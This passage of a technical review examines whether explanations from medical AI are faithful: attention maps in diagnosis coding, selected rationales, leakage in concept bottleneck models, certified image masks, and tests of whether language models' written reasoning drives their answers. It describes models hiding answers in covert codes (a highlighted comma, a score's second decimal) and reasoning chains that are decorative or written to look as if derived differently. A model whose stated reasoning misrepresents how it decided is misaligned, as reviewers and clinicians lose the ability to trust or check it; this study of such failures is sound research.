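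Mullenbach and colleagues evaluated the explanations by showing a physician short passages for 100 predicted codes, chosen by four methods. He rated 46 of CAML's passages as informative and 22 as highly informative. A method that only looked for words resembling the code's official description got 48 and 20, though it had some advantage because the researchers left out cases where it found no matching words. This method does not use CAML, so its passages cannot be a faithful account of how CAML works. The physician still found them about as good as CAML's, so his ratings measure only plausibility.

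Attention became the usual way to explain automated medical coding. *TransICD* (2021) presents maps of highlighted words as a source of "reliability and transparency" for clinicians. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) describes variants of attention with separate weights for each code as the most common design in the field.

### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights generally do not explain predictions. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. One task was to decide whether a summary had the ICD code for diabetes, and the other was to distinguish chronic from acute anemia. The summaries averaged about 2,000 words. The main model was an LSTM that processed each summary in both directions, so the hidden state at any word could contain information from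 the whole text.

Attention weights agreed only modestly with the effect of deleting each word. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.38 and 0.44 on the two tasks, diabetes and anemia. Agreement was similar (0.38 to 0.47) with gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in the numbers representing a word would move the prediction. With a simpler model that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because hidden states mix information from different words, so a large weight at "insulin" also applies to information from other words. Deletion and gradients are also imperfect measures, so weak agreement is a reason to doubt that attention is faithful but does not prove that it is unfaithful.

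Their better-known test looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For each summary, they left the hidden states alone and searched for weights α̃ that were as different as possible from the originals α, on the condition that

|ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

They often found weights that differed from the original ones by nearly the maximum possible amount. This can happen because different weights can produce the same score. For example, if every hidden state in a summary has a value of 2, any weights that add up to 1 give a score of 2.

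For summaries that the model classified as diabetic, however, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are strong evidence of diabetes. No particular passage shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so in the other summaries the weights can be placed almost anywhere without changing the prediction.

Jain and Wallace's test shows that the last step of the model could have reached the same answer with other attention weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) objects that the model never produces those other weights, so nobody would see them as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, similarly object that the model learned its attention weights together with everything else, while Jain and Wallace detached them and chose new ones separately for each summary. Wiegreffe and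 Pinter add that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One replaced the learned weights with equal weights for all words and retrained the model. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, so the learned weights helped on both tasks, though only slightly for anemia. This test is worth running first because weights that a model does not need are unlikely to explain its predictions. But it measures average performance, so it cannot show whether the weights explain the prediction for a given patient.

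They also trained the same model from different random starting points. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely from one run to the next, so a highlighted passage in such a summary may depend more on the random starting point than on the patient.

For the third test, they trained a complete second model a to imitate the predictions of the original model b while using different attention. It minimized

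L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is a measure of the difference between the attention weights, and λ sets how much the second term counts. This answers the objection that no model produces the alternative weights. The diabetes imitator had the same F1 as the original, 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average. Its attention differed by 0.409 on a scale (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) that runs from 0 to about 0.69. For anemia, the attention differed by 0.481 with no loss of accuracy. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the training on both tasks and again obtained accurate models with very different attention.

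Two models can thus agree on nearly every patient but highlight different words, so a hospital cannot conclude from a model's accuracy that the highlighted words are the ones that matter. Both models' weights could still be faithful, because faithfulness depends on how each model reached its own predictions. Similarly, two doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of a chart and both report their reasons correctly.

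In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
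| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Imitator trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they do contain information about which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the imitator's weights are not an equally good alternative, although they worked just as well as the LSTM's for anemia. The diabetes comparison is less fair than it appears, because the imitator that supplied the weights (λ = 0.001) was more extreme than the one that matched the original, and its own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. The test also measures how useful words are for detecting a disease, and weights could pass it without describing how the LSTM reached a particular prediction.

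Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, also found that clinical predictions benefited from some way to emphasize relevant words but depended much less on the exact attention weights. Adding attention to an LSTM that predicted death within a year raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.83. When they replaced the learned weights, without retraining, with weights based on how strongly each word predicts death in a logistic regression, the AUC was still 0.80.

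The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their imitators should concern anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction, and they defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence from the model and the meaning that people give to it. In these terms, an attention weight is correct evidence about one multiplication, but the claim that the model predicted diabetes because of a particular word is an interpretation that needs a separate test.

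### Predicting only from selected passages

An attention model usually gives every word at least a little weight. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made the choice all or nothing. Their selector marks each word with z = 1 (keep) or z = 0 (discard), and their predictor receives only the kept words. The two learn together by minimizing

cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

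The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favors unbroken phrases over scattered words. In a test on beer reviews, which again measured only plausibility, 96.3% of the words selected to predict the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model.

The predictor cannot use discarded text, and this guarantee is exact, as it is for image models that process only the unmasked pixels. But the selector processes the whole note, so its choice of words can still be a Trojan explanation that encodes the answer. The penalty formula can even favor this. Suppose a note contains "metformin 500 mg twice daily", which is good evidence of diabetes. Selecting these five words from the middle of the note adds a penalty of 5λ₁ + 2λ₂. If the selector instead keeps a single comma when the patient has diabetes and a single period when not, the penalty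 is only λ₁ + 2λ₂. Because the two parts learn together, the predictor can learn what each mark means and predict just as accurately. A doctor would notice something wrong with a highlighted comma, but the selector could also encode the answer in clinical words. It might keep "hypertension" whenever the rest of the note shows that the patient has diabetes, and the explanation would look like reasonable evidence from a related condition.

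DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) treat select-then-predict models as faithful by construction, and *ERASER*, their set of tests for models that highlight text, does not test these models' faithfulness. The researchers note that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent, which is doubtful when the two are trained together. Training them separately on passages that people have marked as evidence makes it much less likely that the selector will signal the answer to the predictor through a private code, because the selector learns to imitate the annotators and the predictor learns from the annotators' passages.

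DeYoung and colleagues tried both approaches on articles about clinical trials, where the task is to say whether a treatment changed an outcome. The separately trained system had an F1 of 0.708 on the task, and its selections scored 0.468 for overlap with the annotators' passages. The jointly trained system had an F1 of 0.461 and an overlap of 0.000, but it also used an older kind of word representation, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Judged by the guarantee alone, both sets of selections would count as equally faithful.

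### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For models that can use the whole text, DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its prediction for a text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words that produced a prediction should weaken it. Sufficiency measures how much the prediction weakens when the model is given only those words, so despite its name it should be low, since the words should be enough to produce the same prediction.

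A hypothetical model reads this discharge note: "Admitted with pneumonia. Known type 2 diabetes. Continue metformin." It gives diabetes a probability of 0.95 and also produces the following outputs.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| type 2 diabetes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
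| type 2 diabetes, metformin | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The highlight "pneumonia" fails on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. "Type 2 diabetes" scores very well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because the model can still infer diabetes from metformin after those words are removed. The words may well have influenced the original prediction. Medical notes contain a lot of repeated information, so a low comprehensiveness score often means only that the highlights left out a second piece of evidence.

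Like masked X-rays, the shortened notes are unlike anything in the model's training data, which may itself affect the predictions. Neither measure would detect the comma code. If the predictor receives the selected comma, it returns the original prediction, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score.

Longer highlights tend to score better, and highlighting the whole note would give perfect sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues therefore rank the words by importance, calculate each measure for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. They also score random rankings as a control, which the WeNLEX deletion test lacked.

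On the clinical trial articles, attention agreed far better with the annotators than a random ranking (0.506 against 0.014), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random words. Ranking words by gradients gave almost no agreement with the annotators (0.016) but a comprehensiveness of 0.046. By this measure, the highlights that agreed best with the annotators were no more faithful than random ones. However, the model was not very good at the task, which tends to shrink differences in comprehensiveness. On movie reviews, where the model was highly accurate, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.129, against 0.058 for random words. LIME, a post hoc method that fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the text, scored higher, at 0.187.

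### Recent explanations of medical coding

Research on coding has since moved towards combining attention with other measures. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) uses a method called AttInGrad, which scores each word i for a code as

sᵢ = αᵢ · ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂ŷ/∂xᵢ‖

Here αᵢ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word, and ∂ŷ/∂xᵢ is the gradient. A word scores high only if its weight is large and small changes to xᵢ would affect the prediction. In a 2024 comparison by Edin and colleagues, AttInGrad did better on measures of both faithfulness and plausibility than other methods based on gradients or on altering the input. It was the best of the methods tested, but it may still not be faithful. The model also doesn't produce the whole explanation together with its prediction, because the gradient is calculated separately afterwards.

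*The Anatomy of Evidence* examines two versions of a coding model, one trained with passages that annotators had marked as evidence and one trained without them. Training on marked passages should make the explanations more plausible, but only deletion tests could indicate whether they also become more faithful. Sometimes the model assigns a code but no word scores above the threshold for inclusion, so the explanation is empty. Something in the note must still have produced the code's score, so the explanation is empty because of where the researchers set the threshold, not because the model ignored the text.

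Other researchers replace or supplement the highlights. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) explain a variant of CAML with a simpler model trained to imitate it. A highlighted word does not reveal what information the model has stored there. *Beyond Label Attention* addresses this with dictionary learning, which breaks the numbers that represent each word into a small set of recurring features that people can try to interpret. This could show, for example, whether a large weight on "daily" reflects the word itself or a drug name next to it. Researchers would then have to change that feature and check whether the predicted code changes.

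## Models that predict from named clinical concepts

A concept bottleneck model explains a prediction with named findings instead of highlighted words. It first scores a list of concepts that clinicians use, then predicts from those scores alone. For a nodule (a small rounded spot) on a lung CT scan, the concepts might include spiculation (thin spikes radiating from the edge) and margin (how sharply the edge stands out). A doctor who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and see how the prediction changes.

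Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this name to an older idea and wrote it as two steps:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the scan, g is a network that outputs the list of concept scores ĉ, and f turns those scores into the predicted diagnosis ŷ. The hats distinguish the model's values from the radiologist's concept ratings c and the true diagnosis y.

f receives the concept scores but not the scan, so the scores are exactly what it used to predict the diagnosis. But the score labeled "spiculation" may also depend on features other than spikes, just as a consolidation score can respond to a metal token. Most problems with these models come from this mismatch between a score's label and what the score measures.

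### Three ways to train the two steps

In independent training, g learns to predict the radiologists' ratings, and f separately learns to predict the diagnosis from those same ratings. The two parts meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, errors included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing

L = ℓ(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ ℓ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

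where ℓ measures an error. The first term is the error in the diagnosis, the second adds up the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary classifier whose "concepts" could be anything.

Koh and colleagues compared the three methods on 36,369 knee X-rays. The model had to assess ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and use them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The table gives the typical size of the errors (root mean square error).

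| Training | What f learns from | Error in arthritis grade | Error in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Radiologists' ratings | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished g | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint (λ = 1) | Scores from g while g is still learning | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | – | 0.441 | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. It also gave some protection against shortcuts in a test on bird photographs. When the researchers changed the backgrounds associated with each species, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. A concept such as wing color occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it. Concepts might have helped the pneumonia networks that had learned to identify the hospital, but only if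 consolidation was less strongly correlated with the hospital than the pneumonia label was.

### How a diagnosis leaks into a concept score

Leakage means that concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts. For example, in a set of four nodules, spiculation gives no information about cancer if half of the spiculated nodules and half of the smooth ones are malignant.

| Nodule | Spiculated? | Malignant? | Spiculation score |
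|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.92 |
| B | yes | no | 0.90 |
| C | no | yes | 0.12 |
| D | no | no | 0.10 |

All four scores are correct when rounded to yes or no. A predictor that had only the true concept would be right half the time. But f receives the unrounded scores, and it can classify every nodule correctly with the rule "malignant if the second decimal is 2". A doctor who saw "spiculation 0.92, malignant" would find the explanation reasonable.

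Joint training rewards this code. A common concept loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Scoring nodule B at 0.90 instead of 0.92 raises its loss from 0.083 to 0.105, and scoring C at 0.12 instead of 0.10 raises its loss by about as much. Averaged over the four nodules, the code adds 0.011 to the concept loss. Without the code, f can only guess, which gives a diagnosis loss of ln 2, or 0.693, per nodule, but the code can reduce that loss almost to zero. λ would therefore have to exceed about 60 before joint training favored scores without the code, and a code in smaller decimals would raise this threshold. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same knee X-rays, acknowledges that results depend heavily on λ.

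Sequential training does not solve the problem, even though g learns without any information about the diagnosis. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained g to recognize 4s and 5s in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither, so the right answer was always no. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores, and it was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. The score for 4 depends on how much an image resembles a 4, so it contains some information about the shape of every digit. Similarly, a large smooth nodule might score 0.12 for spiculation and a small one 0.10, so f could use the score to infer size, which helps to predict cancer.

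Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing from the list. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three concepts, but the model had scores for only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999 because its two scores also contained information about the third concept.

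The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts gave no information about the answer. Models with decimal scores were highly accurate anyway, but rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%. The drawback is that rounding treats a doubtful 0.51 the same as a confident 0.99. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about an image.

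### What happens when a clinician corrects a concept

Suppose a radiologist decides that nodule C is spiculated and changes its spiculation score from 0.12 to 1.00. This erases the code hidden in the second decimal, which is now 0, so the prediction switches from malignant to benign even though spiculation is a sign of cancer.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to store that information in the grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

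Corrections can work very well when the scores measure the concepts they are named after. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced two of the model's ten scores with the radiologists' ratings, and the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, independent training gave the best results because its f had been trained on real ratings. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with the correct values slightly increased the error.

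This makes correction a useful test of faithfulness. If using the true concept values makes predictions worse, f must have relied on something other than the concepts. But a model can still leak even if correction improves its predictions. A correction also changes only a number inside the model, so it shows how the prediction depends on the spiculation score, not how spikes affect a patient.

### Measuring leakage

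Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on computer-drawn shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both models scored 100% on the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, and the second was 67.4 percentage points worse.

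They therefore measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For each concept j, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. In the example with four nodules, true spiculation removes none of this uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), does the same for pairs of concepts. It detects, for instance, a spiculation score that reveals more about the margin than real spiculation does.

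To check these measures, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the harm done by replacing all the scores with true values. On artificial data and bird photographs, the correlation with CTL ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. On their one clinical dataset, photographs of skin lesions with 18 concepts, it was 0.49 for CTL and 0.41 for ICL. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had a correlation of −0.06 on the same dataset. CTL predicts this harm better, but a correlation of 0.49 is low enough that a hospital should still test corrections directly.

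They also looked for causes of leakage. It rose when λ was low and when the scores could hold more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final step f that was too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a plain weighted sum for f because people can read it, but if the real rule is more complicated than a sum, g tends to encode the rest of the rule in the concept scores, where nobody can read it.

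Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage over all the concepts at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is how much the scores add to a prediction when the true concepts are already known. One can estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their errors. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly followed the true amount, and they were higher with 50 concepts than with 200. The estimates depended on the choice of classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for real leakage, so small values deserve caution.

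The joint definition can detect codes that CTL misses. Suppose the last decimals of the spiculation and margin scores match in malignant nodules and differ in benign ones, but are otherwise random. CTL is zero for both scores because neither contains extra information about the diagnosis by itself, but comparing their last decimals shows whether the nodule is malignant.

### Training against leakage

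*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses CTL as a training target. Its model, f-CBM, takes images and text as input, and the training loss includes the square of the difference between I(ĉⱼ; y) and I(cⱼ; y), scaled by H(y). In the last step, a layer that adds up one learned curve per concept replaces the weighted sum, much like in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. This makes f more flexible, and people can still read each curve.

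On news articles with photographs, the leakage loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The curves reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and roughly halved the error in the concepts. On bird photographs, the smaller version of f-CBM classified 79.3% correctly, compared with 91.3% for the same network without concepts.

A low CTL is weaker evidence here than usual, because f-CBM was trained directly to lower it, and that training could have moved the information into combinations of scores. The correction test is more convincing. Of the four concept models that Moreau and colleagues compared on the news articles, only f-CBM kept improving as they replaced more scores with the reference values. However, those values came from other AI models rather than from people, and none of the four datasets was clinical.

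### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, since experts cannot name and label everything that matters in an image. A model without leakage therefore has to ignore useful information, and few people will want a model that is much less accurate as a result. The paper instead recommends aiming for "benign" leakage, in which the extra information stays separate from the part of the score that a user corrects.

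To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second prediction error to the training loss, calculated after every concept score is replaced with its true value. The model has to learn to use correct concepts when it gets them and to take from elsewhere only the information they lack.

The main experiment used bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model used the 22 concept scores plus 500 unnamed numbers that could encode any information. It identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained model without the extra numbers identified 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts also helped the model with the extra numbers. Its five largest weights for each species overlapped with the independent model's by 4.31 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.45 between two independent models. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why, given these similarities,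 only one of the models should be called interpretable.

This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but it is less convincing on faithfulness. The 500 unnamed numbers are a direct path from the image to the prediction, and the model gained almost 26 percentage points from information that its concepts do not name. Comparing the largest weights does not show how much that path matters, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Since f is a weighted sum in this model, it would be easy to report the share of each prediction that came from the named concepts. For example, "spiculation and margin account for 40% of this score" would be a partial but faithful explanation.

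The critics' best argument is that the remaining 60% might be a real feature, such as the shape of a bird's tail or the spread of a patient's cancer, but it might also be a shortcut, such as the metal token that identifies the hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Doctors want named concepts partly so that they can notice such shortcuts, which would be hardest to see in an unnamed channel.

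### An exact guarantee about ignored image patches

Even without leakage, a concept score does not show which part of the image it came from. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) built a concept model that makes it possible to prove which parts of a CT image had no influence. They used 764 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung scans in which radiologists rated each nodule. Their six concepts were spiculation, margin, sphericity, lobulation (rounded bulges), texture, and subtlety (how hard the nodule is to spot).

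The model cuts a small image of the nodule into 64 patches and gives each patch a gate between 0 and 1. On new images, it set about two thirds of the gates to exactly 0. A patch with a gate of 0 could still affect the concept scores, either by changing the numbers the network computes for other patches or by adding its own numbers to the final average.

To block the first route, the model multiplies the patch's numbers aᵤ by the gate before any patches mix. The network receives gᵤaᵤ, which is 0 for a closed patch whatever the patch shows. To block the second, it uses the gate again when it computes the score for concept j:

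ĉⱼ = σ(vⱼ · (Σᵤ wᵤⱼhᵤⱼ / Σᵤ wᵤⱼ) + dⱼ)

Here hᵤⱼ is what the network computed at patch u for that concept, vⱼ and dⱼ are learned constants, and σ turns the result into a probability. The weight wᵤⱼ contains gᵤ as a factor, so closed patches have zero weight. The diagnosis depends only on the six concept scores, so it cannot depend on the closed patches either.

The network is a Mamba model, which processes the patches in order and keeps a running summary. Researchers usually describe its step size, an internal quantity, as the mechanism that controls whether a patch enters the summary. Parveen and Zia found that gating the step size was neither necessary nor sufficient for the guarantee, which shows why such claims need testing on a trained model.

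Their test keeps the gates fixed, fills the closed patches with extreme noise or with the value for air, and records the largest change in the model's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities). They ran it on 15 trained models. The largest change was exactly 0 in every model when both routes were blocked, and between 4.1 and 6.7 when either route was left open. A change of 4.1 is enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%.

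The model's AUC with gates was almost the same as without them, 0.8425 against 0.8428. However, the gated model had learned from outlines of the nodules for half of the training patients, and a gated model trained without outlines reached only 0.8041. Using concepts reduced the AUC more, from 0.9079 for an ordinary image network to 0.8454 for the same kind of network with a concept bottleneck.

Replacing concept scores with the radiologists' ratings usually helped, but in one of the five parts of the data it lowered the AUC in all three training runs, in one case from 0.876 to 0.856. Leakage or unusual ratings could be the cause. Parveen and Zia found no more leakage between concepts than the real correlations among the concepts would produce, but their measure does not cover leaked information about the diagnosis.

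### What the mask does not explain

The guarantee holds only for a given set of closed patches, and the model selects that set from the image. Using an earlier version of the model, trained without nodule outlines, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air and let the model recompute its gates. Every patch that had been closed opened, and the concept logits changed by 0.445 on average. Models that predict from selected passages of text have the same weakness.

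Parveen and Zia also tested whether the gates indicate which patches matter most, and wrote down the pass criteria before each experiment. In one test, they replaced patches with air in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction changed. The gates' ranking scored 0.905, far better than a random order (0.655) but worse than three post hoc methods applied to the same model (0.927 to 0.937).

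In a second test, the researchers removed 16 of the 64 patches from each image and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing the patches that the gates ranked highest lowered the AUC from 0.874 to 0.721. Removing the 16 central patches lowered it further, to 0.647, because every image was centered on the nodule. When the researchers shifted the images so that the nodule was off-center, the gates did much better than choosing the central patches, so the gates do follow the nodule.

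In the most revealing test, Parveen and Zia retrained the model after shuffling the concept ratings and diagnoses among the training images, keeping only the nodule outlines correct. Its predictions were no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.480. Yet its gates correlated with those of the properly trained model at 0.993, about the same as the correlation between two properly trained models (0.992). Its separate maps for spiculation, margin and the other concepts were also as similar to the properly trained model's maps as those of two properly trained models were to each other.

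A model that had learned nothing about cancer produced nearly the same mask, with the same exact guarantee. The mask reflects the regions the model learned to select from the outlines. The guarantee covers only what the model did not use, so it cannot explain why the rest mattered. A radiologist who knows that a prediction came entirely from the twenty or so open patches still does not know whether spikes, size or a scanner artifact made the model call the nodule malignant.

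## Whether a language model's written reasoning drives its answer

A language model that writes a chain of thought can use both its written steps and the original case when it answers, whereas the last step of a concept bottleneck model receives only the concept scores. Many researchers still treat the chain as a record of how the model decided. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chains of thought, and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers had based a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

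### Two routes to the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. For a question q, a chain with tokens c₁ to cₙ and an answer a, the probability of the whole output is

P(c, a | q) = P(c₁ | q) · P(c₂ | q, c₁) · … · P(a | q, c₁, …, cₙ)

Suppose an exam question describes a man with kidney injury and mottled skin two weeks after a cardiac catheterization. The model writes "These findings suggest cholesterol embolization" and then picks option B. Its written reasoning can drive this answer because the model computes the answer token from all the preceding text and can use the words "cholesterol embolization" through attention.

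But when producing the answer token, the model can also draw directly on "catheterization" and "mottled skin" in the question, which could lead it to B even if the chain were about something else. A chain can also help regardless of its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after writing meaningless filler tokens, apparently because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers.

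If the model writes its reason after the answer, the order of the factors changes:

P(a, c | q) = P(a | q) · P(c | q, a)

The answer is fixed before the first word of the reason, so the reason cannot have affected it.

Good reasoning alongside a good diagnosis does not show that the reasoning produced the diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and on their reasoning for them. The two scores correlated at 0.85 across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and the paper concludes that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". However, a model that recognized diseases by superficial patterns and then wrote textbook justifications would also tend to do well on both scores or badly on both.

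Some medical models are trained on reasoning chains that another model wrote after seeing the correct answer. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) uses such chains and acknowledges that they explain the answer and do not record how any model found it. In *Med-Agentic* (2026), the prompt includes the diagnosis and the medical image, and instructs the writing model to make its reasoning look as if it had read only text reports. A model trained on such chains learns to imitate reasoning from evidence to an answer, although its examples were written from the answer. It still writes its own chain before its answer, so only an experiment can show whether the chain influences the answer.

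### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the basic experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the first, the researcher truncates the chain of thought and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does with only a quarter of the chain, it probably did not need the rest. In the second, the researcher inserts an error, which should change the answer if the model relies on that step. In the third, the researcher paraphrases the chain, which should not change the answer because the meaning is the same. If the answer does change, it depended on something in the exact wording that a reader would not notice.

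Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied these tests to medicine. They used 14 models: nine open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them specialized in medicine; two open-weight models trained to reason at length; and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each answered 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. (Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, to see whether the chains registered the changed facts.)

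They edited the reasoning chains in seven ways. They kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence, swapped two neighboring steps, replaced words with synonyms, or reversed the order of two phrases joined by "and". They then removed the original answer and had the model continue from the edited chain.

By the study's measure of early commitment, most models had settled on an answer before the chain of reasoning ended. In the nine open-weight models whose chains were long enough to cut, 64% to 93% of answers stayed the same when the chain was cut short, and both reasoning models reached 93%. But the measure is lenient, because it counts an answer as settled early if it survives any one of three cuts, including the one that leaves three quarters of the chain in place. The model also continues writing after the cut, so it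 can produce the missing steps again. A stricter test would make the model answer immediately after the cut.

Corrupting the chains barely affected accuracy. Averaged over five kinds of edit, the median change was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. GPT-4o scored 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82%, both with and without the edits. Xu and colleagues conclude that the chains are largely "decorative", meaning they do not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which would also require the chain to misdescribe what drove the answer.

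However, accuracy can stay the same even when many answers depend on the chain. For example, an edit that turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right leaves accuracy unchanged. The study's figures suggest that something like this happened. The table covers the seven general and medical models with chains long enough to cut.

| Model | Answers changed by truncation | By deleting a step | By changing a number | By inserting an irrelevant sentence | Average change in accuracy (points) |
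|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 22% | 15% | 15% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 15% | 16% | −0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 6% | 3% | 3% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 0% | 1% | −1.2 |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 12% | 5% | 5% | +0.6 |
| Meditron-7B | 53% | 43% | 41% | 40% | −3.2 |

Truncating the chain of reasoning changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, while adding an irrelevant sentence changed only 1%, so the later part of the chain mattered on a substantial minority of questions. In Meditron-7B, adding an irrelevant sentence changed nearly as many answers as truncation did, so its answers seem to be unstable whatever the edit.

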